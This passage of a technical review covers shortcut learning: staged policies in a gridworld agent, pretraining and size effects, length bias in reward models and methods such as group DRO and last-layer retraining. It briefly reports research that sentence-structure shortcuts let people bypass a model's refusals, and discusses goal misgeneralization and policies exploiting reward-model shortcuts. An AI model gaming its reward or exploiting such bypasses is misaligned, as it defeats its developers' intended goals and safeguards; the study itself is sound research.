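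The researchers estimated λ for 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, settings they chose because most runs then showed both transitions:

| Phase | Policy | Mean estimated λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Go to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Go to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell and the estimated λ rose sharply at each transition, as in the "opposing staircases" of the polygon networks. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can pass through a corner-seeking phase and still reach the intended goal. The ranking by λ is also plausible, because the first policy ignores the input and the third has to compare two positions in every direction.

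The corner is a poor proxy at this α, though. Based on a count of grid positions, the second policy reaches a randomly placed cheese only about 29% of the time, so it fails in roughly 42% of training episodes. In CoinRun and in the mazes with a small α, the proxy fails in a few percent of levels at most. The gridworld therefore shows agents abandoning a proxy that often fails in training, but not how long they would keep one that rarely fails, which is the more worrying case.

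The estimates of λ warrant some caution because regret is bounded. Once the sampling has disturbed the parameters enough to ruin the policy, regret can hardly rise further, whereas a bad network's cross-entropy loss can keep growing and so stays informative. The researchers tuned the sampling to avoid this problem and averaged each estimate over five separate walks.

### Skipped phases and falling complexity

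Not every run went through all three phases. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, every run went straight from the first phase to the third. With γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped the second phase. This is consistent with the theory, since a Bayesian learner skips an intermediate solution that reduces regret too little for the complexity it adds. When γ is close to 1, wandering towards the corner loses little reward compared with heading straight there, so the second phase reduces regret by less. But the paper doesn't calculate whether the phases that appeared reduced regret enough for their added complexity and the skipped ones didn't.

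During the third phase, the estimated λ gradually fell in every run, while the policy and its regret barely changed. The researchers think training was moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. A Bayesian learner would favour the simpler of two networks with equal regret, so the fall is consistent with the theory. But the estimate may also have fallen because the agent became more certain of its moves, so that the same disturbance to its weights changed its behaviour less. This could happen even if the network computed its moves in much the same way.

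### Does the complexity tradeoff explain the timing?

An appendix to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* predicts when agents move from the first phase to the second. The formula, in training steps, is

$$-180.2 + 687.9\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

It fits the runs with an R² of 0.993 and a worst error of 9.1%. For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it gives about 990 steps. However, the researchers fitted its three coefficients to the observed transition times. It uses neither λ nor n*, and it doesn't cover the later move to the intended goal. The fit therefore shows that the timing is regular, but it doesn't show that the free energy formula can predict that timing.

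According to the paper, a lower γ and a higher α should both increase the incentive to leave the first phase. Agents did leave sooner when γ was lower, but, contrary to the theory, they left about 69 steps later for each 0.1 increase in α. A Bayesian learner would switch sooner as the regret gap widened, unless the complexity gap widened too.

The published numbers also allow a rough check of the second transition, which the paper doesn't attempt. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the geometry of the grid gives a regret gap of about 0.37 between the corner policy and the optimal one. The estimated complexity gap is about 200. With these values, the formula gives an n* of about 4,600 episodes.

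The agents train on 9,600 episodes per step, so a Bayesian learner would have enough evidence to go to the cheese before the first step ended. In the paper's main example, the agent was still not reliably seeking the cheese after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million episodes. The estimates of λ are uncertain, but no plausible error could explain this delay. The complexity gap would have to exceed 400,000 to keep the corner policy ahead for that long, and λ can't be more than half the network's roughly 200,000 parameters.

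The experiment doesn't show that a proxy phase was Bayes-optimal at the number of episodes the agent had seen, and with the original weight on regret, the formula implies that the corner phase wasn't. The scale of rewards is arbitrary, so giving each episode's regret only about a two-thousandth of that weight would move the predicted switch to near step 2,000. But nobody has an independent reason for choosing the smaller weight, and if it were chosen to match the result, the result would no longer test the formula.

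The paper suggests that a simpler, Bayes-optimal policy may keep an agent from reaching the best one, and it cites goal misgeneralization as a possible example. This explanation is still reasonable when α is zero, because the corner policy and the intended one have equal regret and λ alone could determine which one the agent reaches. It accounts for the plateaus at α = 0.6 much less well.

### A gradient explanation for the same phases

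The corner phases could instead come from the training signal. Before the network responds to the position of the cheese, it can only learn which moves are good on average. At α = 0.6, about 40% of episodes have the cheese in the corner, and these all favour moving up and left. The other episodes favour different directions and largely cancel out. The agent would therefore learn to go up and left first even if that policy were no simpler than the alternatives. At α = 1 there is no average direction to learn, which fits the absence of corner phases there.

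The training method can also explain why the agent then gets stuck. The signal for changing a move's score is proportional to the move's current probability, because an agent learns little about moves it rarely makes. Each of the four moves starts with a probability of about 25%. Once the probabilities of moving right and down have each fallen to 0.1%, the signal for each of those moves is about 250 times weaker, even though the agent needs them when the cheese is to its right or below it.

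This resembles gradient starvation. It also suggests that the corner policies may not be local minima. The network never gives a move a probability of exactly zero, and a mouse just to the left of the cheese would do better if it moved right slightly more often. The loss may therefore fall all the way along the path out of the corner phase, but with a very small gradient.

Both explanations predict that regret falls and complexity rises from one phase to the next, so this pattern doesn't show which is right. One test would be to force the agent to try each move at least 5% of the time during training, without changing the network or the rewards. If the second phase then became much shorter, a lack of signal would be the more likely explanation.

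According to the paper, nobody has worked out how the posterior relates to ordinary training of agents, and there are unsolved problems even in much simpler games than this one. Levine poses a one-dimensional version of the coin problem to mathematicians, which is still unsolved for networks of finite width.

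## Do pretraining and larger models reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Developers usually pretrain a language model before they fine-tune it for a task. According to the account based on singular learning theory, pretraining should reduce reliance on a shortcut if it makes the intended feature simpler to use relative to the shortcut, but not if it simplifies both by the same amount.

Pretraining can affect the free energy in two ways. The pretrained parameters act like a prior for fine-tuning, because solutions near them are easier to reach. This prior adds a constant to the log-odds. If fine-tuning changes the network only a little, pretraining may also shrink the effective complexity gap Δλ, because a network that already computes the intended feature has less left to learn.

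In the earlier example with Δλ = 10 and 1% of examples breaking the shortcut, an ideal learner needed about 13 exceptions before it preferred the intended solution. If pretraining gives the intended solution a head start of 20 nats, about 8 exceptions are enough. With a head start above 42 nats, the shortcut doesn't lead at any sample size. But if pretraining gives the shortcut the same head start, the two cancel and the learner again needs about 13 exceptions. This could easily happen, because a model pretrained on text learns about capital letters and sentence length as well as grammar.

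The account does not predict whether larger models generally rely less on shortcuts. Extra parameters might make the intended solution simpler or more complex relative to the shortcut, and they also make it easier to memorise exceptions.

### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested pretraining most directly, in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on four amounts of text from 1 million to 1 billion words, with three copies for each amount. They also used the published RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

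They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks that paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In the basic version of each task, the two features always occurred together in the training sentences. In one task, for example, every positive training sentence had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while negative sentences had neither property. The test sentences had one property without the other. In other versions, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with sentences that had only one of the two features.

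| Words of pretraining | Share of exceptions at which the linguistic feature overtakes the surface one | Number of exceptions | Implied complexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully reached at 1% | More than 100 | Above 61 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 | 22 to 61 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 | 9 to 22 |
| About 30 billion | Around 0%, with mixed results | None for some tasks | Near 0 |

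The last column is a rough calculation from the formula for n*, not a measurement by Warstadt and colleagues. It gives the gap at which an ideal learner with 10,000 examples would switch, and it combines any real difference in λ with the effect of the prior.

The trend is clear, but the amount of pretraining text may not be the only cause. The researchers also allowed smaller networks for the smaller amounts of text, and RoBERTa-base was the largest size they considered. RoBERTa-base was also pretrained on news and web pages, while the other models were pretrained only on Wikipedia and self-published books.

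The results varied widely between surface features. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length even without exceptions, but they strongly preferred title case (capitalising words as in a headline) to the linguistic features. When title case competed with an irregular past-tense verb, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 exceptions to learn the verb rule reliably. RoBERTa-base needed only 10, and the models pretrained on 1 million words never learned it.

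Warstadt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on tasks where only one feature predicted the label. Nearly all the models succeeded, even with 1 million words of pretraining, though two grammatical features, such as the difference between "eager to sleep" and "likely to sleep", took about 100 million words. So the models could use most of the linguistic features with far less pretraining than they needed to rely on them over surface features. This fits the prediction that making the intended feature easy to extract isn't enough when the surface feature is easy to extract too. It also agrees with Lovering and colleagues' finding that the number of exceptions to the shortcut needed in training depends on how extractable the two features are relative to each other.

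### Pretrained models still needed exceptions

RoBERTa-base sometimes chose the linguistic feature with no exceptions at all, but this didn't carry over to a harder task. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI, where the shortcut is word overlap, and compared it with other networks. These came in two sizes, "base" with about 110 million parameters and "large" with about 340 million:

| Network | Pretraining text | Ordinary MNLI pairs | HANS | Reordered questions |
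|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Half of the HANS examples fit the shortcut, so a network that always used it would score 50%. More parameters and more pretraining text both raised accuracy above this level. RoBERTa-base scored slightly higher than BERT-large, which had three times as many parameters but was pretrained on a tenth as much text. But on the reordered questions, neither model size nor the amount of text made much difference.

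The gains on HANS mostly disappeared when Tu and colleagues removed the exceptions from MNLI, although RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others. Pretraining therefore helped these models learn more from the exceptions in their training data, but it mostly didn't make up for missing ones.

Warstadt and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference between tasks. Deciding whether one sentence implies another takes a combination of grammar, word meanings and knowledge of the world, so a model may need far more pretraining to prefer that combination than to prefer a single verb form.

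### When larger networks did worse

The larger networks did better on HANS, but *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger networks can also rely more on shortcuts. It studied networks with more than enough parameters to fit every training example, trained with reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight so that every group counts equally. The few waterbirds on land then matter as much in total as the thousands of landbirds on land.

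On CelebA, the narrowest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group, while the widest networks, which fitted every training example, had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a classifier that used only 90 features. Classifiers that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

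Their explanation is that a small network can't memorise the exceptions, so the extra weight on them forces it to use the intended feature. A large network can fit every example by using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions. The loss on the exceptions is then near zero, so giving them extra weight changes very little. If the intended feature is noisy, relying on it would leave more examples to memorise than relying on the shortcut.

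They tested this with simulated data in which 90% of 3,000 examples fitted the shortcut and the intended feature was much noisier. Larger models again did worse on the exceptions. When they removed the shortcut or made exceptions as common as ordinary examples, larger models did better instead. This is fairly strong evidence that larger models did worse because of the shortcut, at least in that setting.

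In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result without reweighting. On Waterbirds, a pretrained image network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained BERT models also did better on the worst group in MNLI. Size made no clear difference on CelebA, and it neither helped nor hurt networks that started from random parameters.

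Reweighting helps reconcile the two results. Sagawa and colleagues' small networks did well on the worst group because of reweighting, and their larger networks lost that benefit. Without reweighting, their networks did badly on that group at every size. Pham and colleagues trained without reweighting, so their larger networks did not have this benefit to lose.

Studies also made models larger in different ways. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues added more random combinations of the outputs of a fixed 18-layer network, which gave the classifier more capacity to memorise but no better information about birds. A pretrained 152-layer network probably does provide better information. When Pham and colleagues widened only the last layer of a network, the worst-group error on Waterbirds settled at about 50%.

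Extra depth can also hurt networks without pretraining, as in the synthetic experiments of Hermann and colleagues. Across all these studies, larger networks did better when they had better pretrained features, and worse when the extra capacity mainly helped them avoid using the intended feature.

### Fine-tuning newer language models

These experiments are several years old, and their language models had at most a few hundred million parameters. Newer, far larger models can still learn shortcuts during fine-tuning. Shuieh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with misleading patterns, and found no consistent benefit from size.

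In one instruction-following task with misleading patterns in 10% of the data, accuracy under direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) rose with model size, from 37.4% to 40.4% to 42.4%. With the patterns in 90% of the data, accuracy under ordinary fine-tuning fell with size, from 33.8% to 33.4% to 31.4%. In another task, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% with preference optimisation, while the 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.3%. Such a large gap may reflect unstable training more than size, since most other results on that task were also close to zero.

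*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied smaller models, from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which learned facts about individuals and were supposed to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar ones. It reports that stronger spurious correlations reduced both the recall of known facts and the rate of appropriate refusals, and that larger models had the same problem.

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely on shortcuts that it didn't rely on after pretraining. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that gradient updates don't separate what made the task learnable from what merely accompanied it in the data. A small, carefully chosen dataset may be especially risky because the way someone collected it can give all its examples the same accidental properties.

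One such property is sentence structure. If questions about one topic in a fine-tuning set tend to share a grammatical pattern, a model can learn to associate the two. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models rely on such associations, and that people can exploit them to bypass a model's refusals. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 4, because the researchers couldn't confirm that those models had been trained on the dataset in question. They also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering.

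Models that handle both pictures and text also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 misleading patterns found in real visual questions, and even the best models often relied on the patterns.

### Shortcuts in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a shortcut from the examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In the hindsight neglect test, each example describes a bet and asks whether it was worth taking. The right answer depends on the expected value, but in all the examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so judging by the outcome gives the same answers. The model is then asked about a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value.

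Larger models did worse on this test in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes the experiment, reports that models started near chance and fell below it once their training used around 10²² arithmetic operations. Scoring below chance suggests that the models had become better at following the wrong pattern in the examples.

That result doesn't describe current models well. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini) the nine tasks from the same competition. Longer reasoning mostly improved accuracy or made no difference. But it made the models less accurate on new tasks that the researchers designed. They concluded that the failures on the two sets of tasks probably come from different faulty rules of thumb.

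Results are similarly mixed for models that handle pictures. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) retested 375 cases in which a larger open-weight model had lost to a smaller one. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger models recovered 43.5% of the questions they had lost, but the smaller model stayed clearly ahead in about a quarter of the cases. These failures aren't all shortcuts, since attractive wrong answers are only one of the explanations the researchers suggest.

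### Reasoning and tool use

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers might reduce reliance on shortcuts. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) tracked models during this training and compared their accuracy on mathematics problems with their accuracy on versions of the same problems containing irrelevant statements. As the gap between the two shrank, the models' answers came to depend more on their written reasoning. This correlation doesn't show that better reasoning caused the models to ignore the irrelevant statements.

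The reward can also teach a new shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematics questions with a Python interpreter. The factual questions always came with a pair of empty answer tags. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web, even though the question needed code.

The type of question and the tags went together in training, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun. A large pretrained model can presumably tell a mathematics question from a factual one, but using that difference instead of the tags would not have increased its reward.

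### Reward models that favour length

Reward models are a particularly important case because they help train other models. A reward model scores answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. They then train a language model to get high scores, so the language model can learn to produce answers that fit the reward model's shortcuts.

The best-known shortcut is length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a reward model based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on about 75,000 pairs of answers. It tested the model on RM-Bench, which rewrites the same answers in a short style, a detailed style, and a detailed style with formatting such as headings and lists. The model preferred the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when both answers had the same style, and 42.4%,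 which is worse than guessing, when the wrong answer was more elaborate. For mathematics, accuracy fell from 88.7% when the correct answer was more elaborate to 21.4% when the wrong one was.

Reward models amplify a weak preference for longer answers in their training data into a strong one. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. Guessing from length alone would achieve only about 1% to 5% of the possible reduction in loss, so length is a much weaker shortcut than the background in Waterbirds.

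The free energy account doesn't easily explain this as a long-lasting simple phase, because length alone fits the data so badly that an ideal learner would soon add other features. But that learner might never drop length completely. If people slightly prefer longer answers, length helps predict their choices even for a model that also evaluates the content. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves something similar for a simpler kind of model, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on new data from the same source. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove that advantage.

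Results from models of different sizes also suggest that the training data matters more than the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues used methods based on singular learning theory to calculate new weights for the training pairs, then retrained the model. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points where style was misleading and fell by 14.0 where style was helpful. The same weights reduced the bias in versions with 2 and 27 billion parameters, so the three sizes seem to learn the shortcut from much the same pairs.

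### A bias that changes direction

Developers have tried to remove the preference for length by selecting the training pairs more carefully. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including recent ones with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. It compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a correct answer of about 170 words, then with a correct one stretched to about 480 words.

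All five models had a significant length bias, but its direction varied. An older model scored longer answers higher, while several of the newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that the reward models it used for comparison scored longer mathematical answers markedly lower. So selecting the data changed the length bias but did not remove it.

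Features other than length also cause problems. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined a similar range of features by adding lists, jargon, flattery or vague statements to an answer while keeping the rest much the same.

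A good benchmark score doesn't rule these shortcuts out. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for surface patterns in RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. In the part that tests whether answers stay focused, nine of the ten strongest patterns didn't depend on particular words. Most of those nine were greater length or heavier formatting in the rejected answers, so a reward model that only penalises length could do well there. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label with an odds ratio of 161, meaning the odds of that label were 161 times as high for answers containing one. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. The analysis covers only the data, so it shows which shortcuts would work on the test but not which ones any model uses.

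Replacing the reward model with a written list of criteria may not solve the problem either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a study in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that an answer met by including something. Longer answers were more likely to meet those criteria, so answers grew longer during training even without a learned preference for length.

### Having the information and using it

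Many of these failures happen in models that have enough information to avoid them. Researchers often check for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to report the right value when other values competed with it. When the model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

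Sometimes researchers don't need a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered "yes" to every question on a balanced test, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by more when "yes" was correct. Raising the gap required for a "yes" answer increased accuracy to 81%. The model had the relevant information almost until the last step, but a strong bias toward "yes" hid it.

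Probes can take shortcuts too, so their results need careful interpretation. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) trained probes to report the colour of a particular node in a diagram, node A. On some parts of the picture, a probe reached 100% accuracy by reporting whatever colour was there, without detecting whether it belonged to node A. The researchers added diagrams without node A to the training data, so the probe had to learn when no answer was available.

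Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present in the model. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) stresses that this doesn't establish that the model uses it, and neither do correct answers. A model that always assumes a constraint applies will fail only on questions where it doesn't.

The same caution applies to Warstadt and colleagues' control tasks, because fine-tuning a whole network on thousands of labelled sentences could teach it part of a feature. Success therefore doesn't prove that the feature was fully there beforehand. But if pretraining has already supplied both features, switching from one to the other may require only a small change near the output. The effective complexity gap would then be small, which would help explain why RoBERTa-base sometimes needed only ten exceptions. A network could also keep using a shortcut when a small change would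 give it a better solution, because nothing in its training data favoured that change.

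## What moves training off a shortcut?

A network can contain the information it needs and still rely on a shortcut, so more data doesn't always help. Some methods enlarge the loss gap by making examples where the shortcut fails more common or giving them more weight. Others change the complexity gap so that the shortcut is no longer the simpler solution. Still others change the path of training without changing either gap, for example through the loss function or the starting parameters. Which method works should depend on whether too little data, an exact tie, a barrier or a vanished gradient is keeping the network on the shortcut.

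### Adding and reweighting exceptions

The most direct way to enlarge the loss gap is to collect new examples that break the shortcut. If the shortcut and the intended solution had exactly equal loss, these examples end the tie. They also add independent evidence for the intended solution and strengthen its gradient. Randomly placed coins did this for the CoinRun agents, and minimax-regret training searches for such levels automatically. However, developers have to know the shortcut and have a source of counterexamples. New data also doesn't guarantee a downhill route to the intended solution, so a barrier could remain.

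Reweighting relies on exceptions to the shortcut already in the training set. About 5% of Waterbirds pictures are exceptions, so counting each one 19 times gives them the same total weight as the ordinary pictures. The best possible loss for a background rule then rises from 0.20 to 0.69, which is no better than guessing. By the formula of Qiu and colleagues, a fully learned shortcut would cut the signal for the intended feature to 19% of its normal strength without reweighting, and reweighting restores it.

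No weight helps when there are no exceptions, and extra weight changes little once a large network has memorised them.

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this problem with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Developers first label every training example with its group, such as "waterbird on land". Training then minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

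Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group g. The results on the worst group depended heavily on how closely the network fitted its training data:

| Training set-up | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, trained to the end | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
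| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted nearly every training picture, so group DRO had little loss left to reduce in any group. When a strong penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit, ordinary training did poorly on the rare groups, while group DRO learned a rule that worked for them. On the MNLI sentence pairs, early stopping helped group DRO in the same way, but a stronger penalty didn't.

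Giving a small group extra weight can't fully make up for its lack of examples. In the group DRO network with the strong penalty, accuracy fell from training pictures to test pictures by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 point for the largest.

### Using a network's early mistakes

Labelling every example is expensive, so *Just Train Twice* tries to find the exceptions automatically. It trains an ordinary network for a limited time and records which training examples the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network with many extra copies of those examples. Across four datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO.

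The method works only if the first network relies mainly on the shortcut when its training stops. This seems to hold on Waterbirds, where the early-stopped network of Sagawa and colleagues classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training pictures correctly. A list of its mistakes would include nearly all of that group. But suppose that 5% of a dataset's examples are exceptions, and compare two made-up cases:

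| | Shortcut learned clearly first | Both features learned together |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions the first network gets wrong | 90% | 50% |
| Ordinary examples it gets wrong | 1% | 20% |
| Share of its mistakes that are exceptions | 83% | 12% |
| Share of exceptions after counting each mistake 20 times | 44% | 10% |

When the network learns both features together, most of the copied examples are ordinary but difficult ones. The shortcut works on those, so the loss gap grows much less.

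Qiu and colleagues measured this failure on a staircase task and on their cat-and-dog pictures. They calculated the overlap between the examples a method picked out and the true exceptions, as a share of all the examples in either set. The overlap stayed below 0.5 no matter when they stopped training the first network. After retraining with the best selection, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircase and 53% on the pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The methods also did badly at finding exceptions in the real datasets the researchers tested.

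Yang and colleagues use their result on the first training steps to show when a method should be able to separate a class's ordinary examples from its exceptions early in training. A strong shortcut pushes the outputs for the two groups in opposite directions. If the shortcut is weak or exceptions are common, noise can hide the separation.

SPARE groups the examples in each class by the network's output after one or two passes through the training data, then samples the smaller groups more often. In the SPARE paper's comparison on Waterbirds, it reached 91.6% accuracy on the worst group, against 83.1% for Just Train Twice and 89.9% for group DRO. It works only if the shortcut shows up early, and Qiu and colleagues found that it also had trouble on their harder tasks.

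Reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can also increase its reliance on another. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the label. Yang and colleagues ran Just Train Twice with mistakes from the first pass through the data. Accuracy fell by 8.1 points when only the background was misleading and by 13.3 when only the object was. With mistakes from the second pass, the falls were 23.3 and 5.3, so the model relied less on the object but more on the background. Yang and colleagues explain that the method finds too few exceptions and has to give them a very large weight, which strengthens any other shortcut those examples share.

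### Training on a tenth of the data

Fazla and Hashemi's memorisation-guided method discards most of the data instead of adding weight to the exceptions. It first trains a deliberately biased network. After each pass, it gives the most weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which reinforces whatever the network learned first. A second network then trains with the first one's predictions added to its own, so it mainly has to learn what the first can't explain.

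Each example gets one score from each network, equal to its average loss over that network's training. This average is an easily computed substitute for how much the network must memorise the example. A high score from the biased network suggests that the shortcut fails on that example. The method selects these high-scoring examples first, then fills the remaining places with ordinary examples, using the other network's score to cover a range of difficulty. An ordinary network then trains on the selection.

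Fazla and Hashemi selected 10% of each dataset and compared worst-group accuracy with two alternatives:

| Dataset | Ordinary training on all the data | Random tenth with equal groups | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.2% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| A version of UrbanCars | 66.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

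Training on the selected tenth worked well without group labels, although average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a random selection with equal groups worked about as well, so group balance probably explains most of the improvement there. The ordinary network on Waterbirds also scored far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for ordinary training, so differences of a few points between methods in separate papers mean little.

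A shortage of data can't explain why discarding data helps. If the selection includes all the roughly 240 exceptions in Waterbirds, they make up half of the 480 selected pictures. A background rule then has a total loss of about 330 nats, compared with about 950 on the full training set. By the free energy formula, an ideal learner would therefore gain less by leaving the shortcut on the selected pictures than on the full set.

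The improvement fits gradient starvation and memorisation much better, because in a balanced selection the background is useless from the first step.

### Changing which solution is simpler

When the shortcut and the intended solution have exactly equal loss, the free energy formula favors the one with lower complexity, λ. But λ depends on the data as well as the network, so a different mixture of ordinary examples might make the shortcut the more complex solution. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) develops a procedure for choosing that mixture.

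They start with networks that have already learned each solution. Around each network, they run a random walk like the one Lau and colleagues use to estimate λ, and record how each example's loss varies together with the overall loss. This gives the example's susceptibility, which is how much the solution's estimated complexity would change if that example had slightly more weight. Measuring it doesn't require retraining the network.

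The susceptibilities form a table χ with one row per solution and one column per training example. A small change dh in the weights of the examples changes the complexities by

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

Wang and Murfet invert this relationship to find the smallest change in the data that produces a desired change in complexity. They use a pseudoinverse because χ isn't square. In the simplest case, each example's extra weight is proportional to its susceptibility for the unwanted solution minus its susceptibility for the wanted one.

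They tested the procedure on sequences of brackets. The network has to accept correctly nested sequences, such as "(())", and reject the rest. The shortcut is to check only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The shortcut wrongly accepts ")(", but the training set contains no sequences of this kind, so the shortcut and the correct rule both fit the training set perfectly.

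Two kinds of sequence stood out in the measurements. "Almost nested" sequences, which should make the nesting rule more complex, are correct apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences, which should make the counting rule more complex, have two brackets too many of one kind and tend to have closing brackets ahead of opening ones, as in "))()". Both rules reject all of these sequences, so they still fit the training data equally well after the sequences are added.

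Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the kind of sequence that training left out. A network that follows the nesting rule scores 100% on this test, and one that only counts scores 0%:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the separating sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested sequences | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal sequences | 49.7% |

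So the procedure moved every network towards the shortcut but only some away from it. Wang and Murfet think this is because almost-nested sequences were much rarer in the original data, so adding them had a larger effect.

The complexity measurements only partly matched the plan. Almost-nested sequences raised the estimated λ of the nesting solution and barely changed that of the counting solution, as intended. Almost-equal sequences were supposed to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both solutions. They lowered it more for nesting, so the gap between the two still moved in the intended direction. The formula assumes tiny changes to the data, but these changes replaced a large part of it.

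This is some of the best evidence that changing λ can change what a network learns, because the intervention on the data introduced no exceptions. But it doesn't rule out a gradient explanation. Almost-nested sequences go wrong only at the end, where a total count is enough to detect them, while almost-equal sequences go wrong along the way, which rewards a network for tracking bracket order. A stronger training signal for the favoured rule could therefore produce the same two shifts.

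The networks also responded less sharply than a Bayesian learner would. With 200,000 training sequences, a complexity gap of just 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1, ignoring constants, so a Bayesian learner would almost always choose the same rule. The trained networks, however, gave mixed results on the original data.

In practice, patterning requires a lot of advance knowledge. Wang and Murfet used the separating sequences to tell which rule each network had learned, and someone who has such examples could usually add them to the training set instead. The measurements also take a lot of computation. In a separate experiment on a language model with 3 million parameters, they took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

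### Retraining only the last layer

Spectral decoupling and smaller batches change the path of training without changing which examples the network trains on. Developers can also change where training starts. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) start from a network that has already learned the shortcut. They freeze every layer except the last, which they retrain on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. The new set also enlarges the loss gap, but only the last layer, a small part of the network, can change in response.

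This worked well on Waterbirds, where Fazla and Hashemi list a worst-group accuracy of 92.1%, slightly above both group DRO and their own method. The last layer only computes weighted sums of the units before it, so those units must already have carried most of the information about the bird. Ordinary training had therefore learned or kept the intended feature but given it too little influence on the answer.

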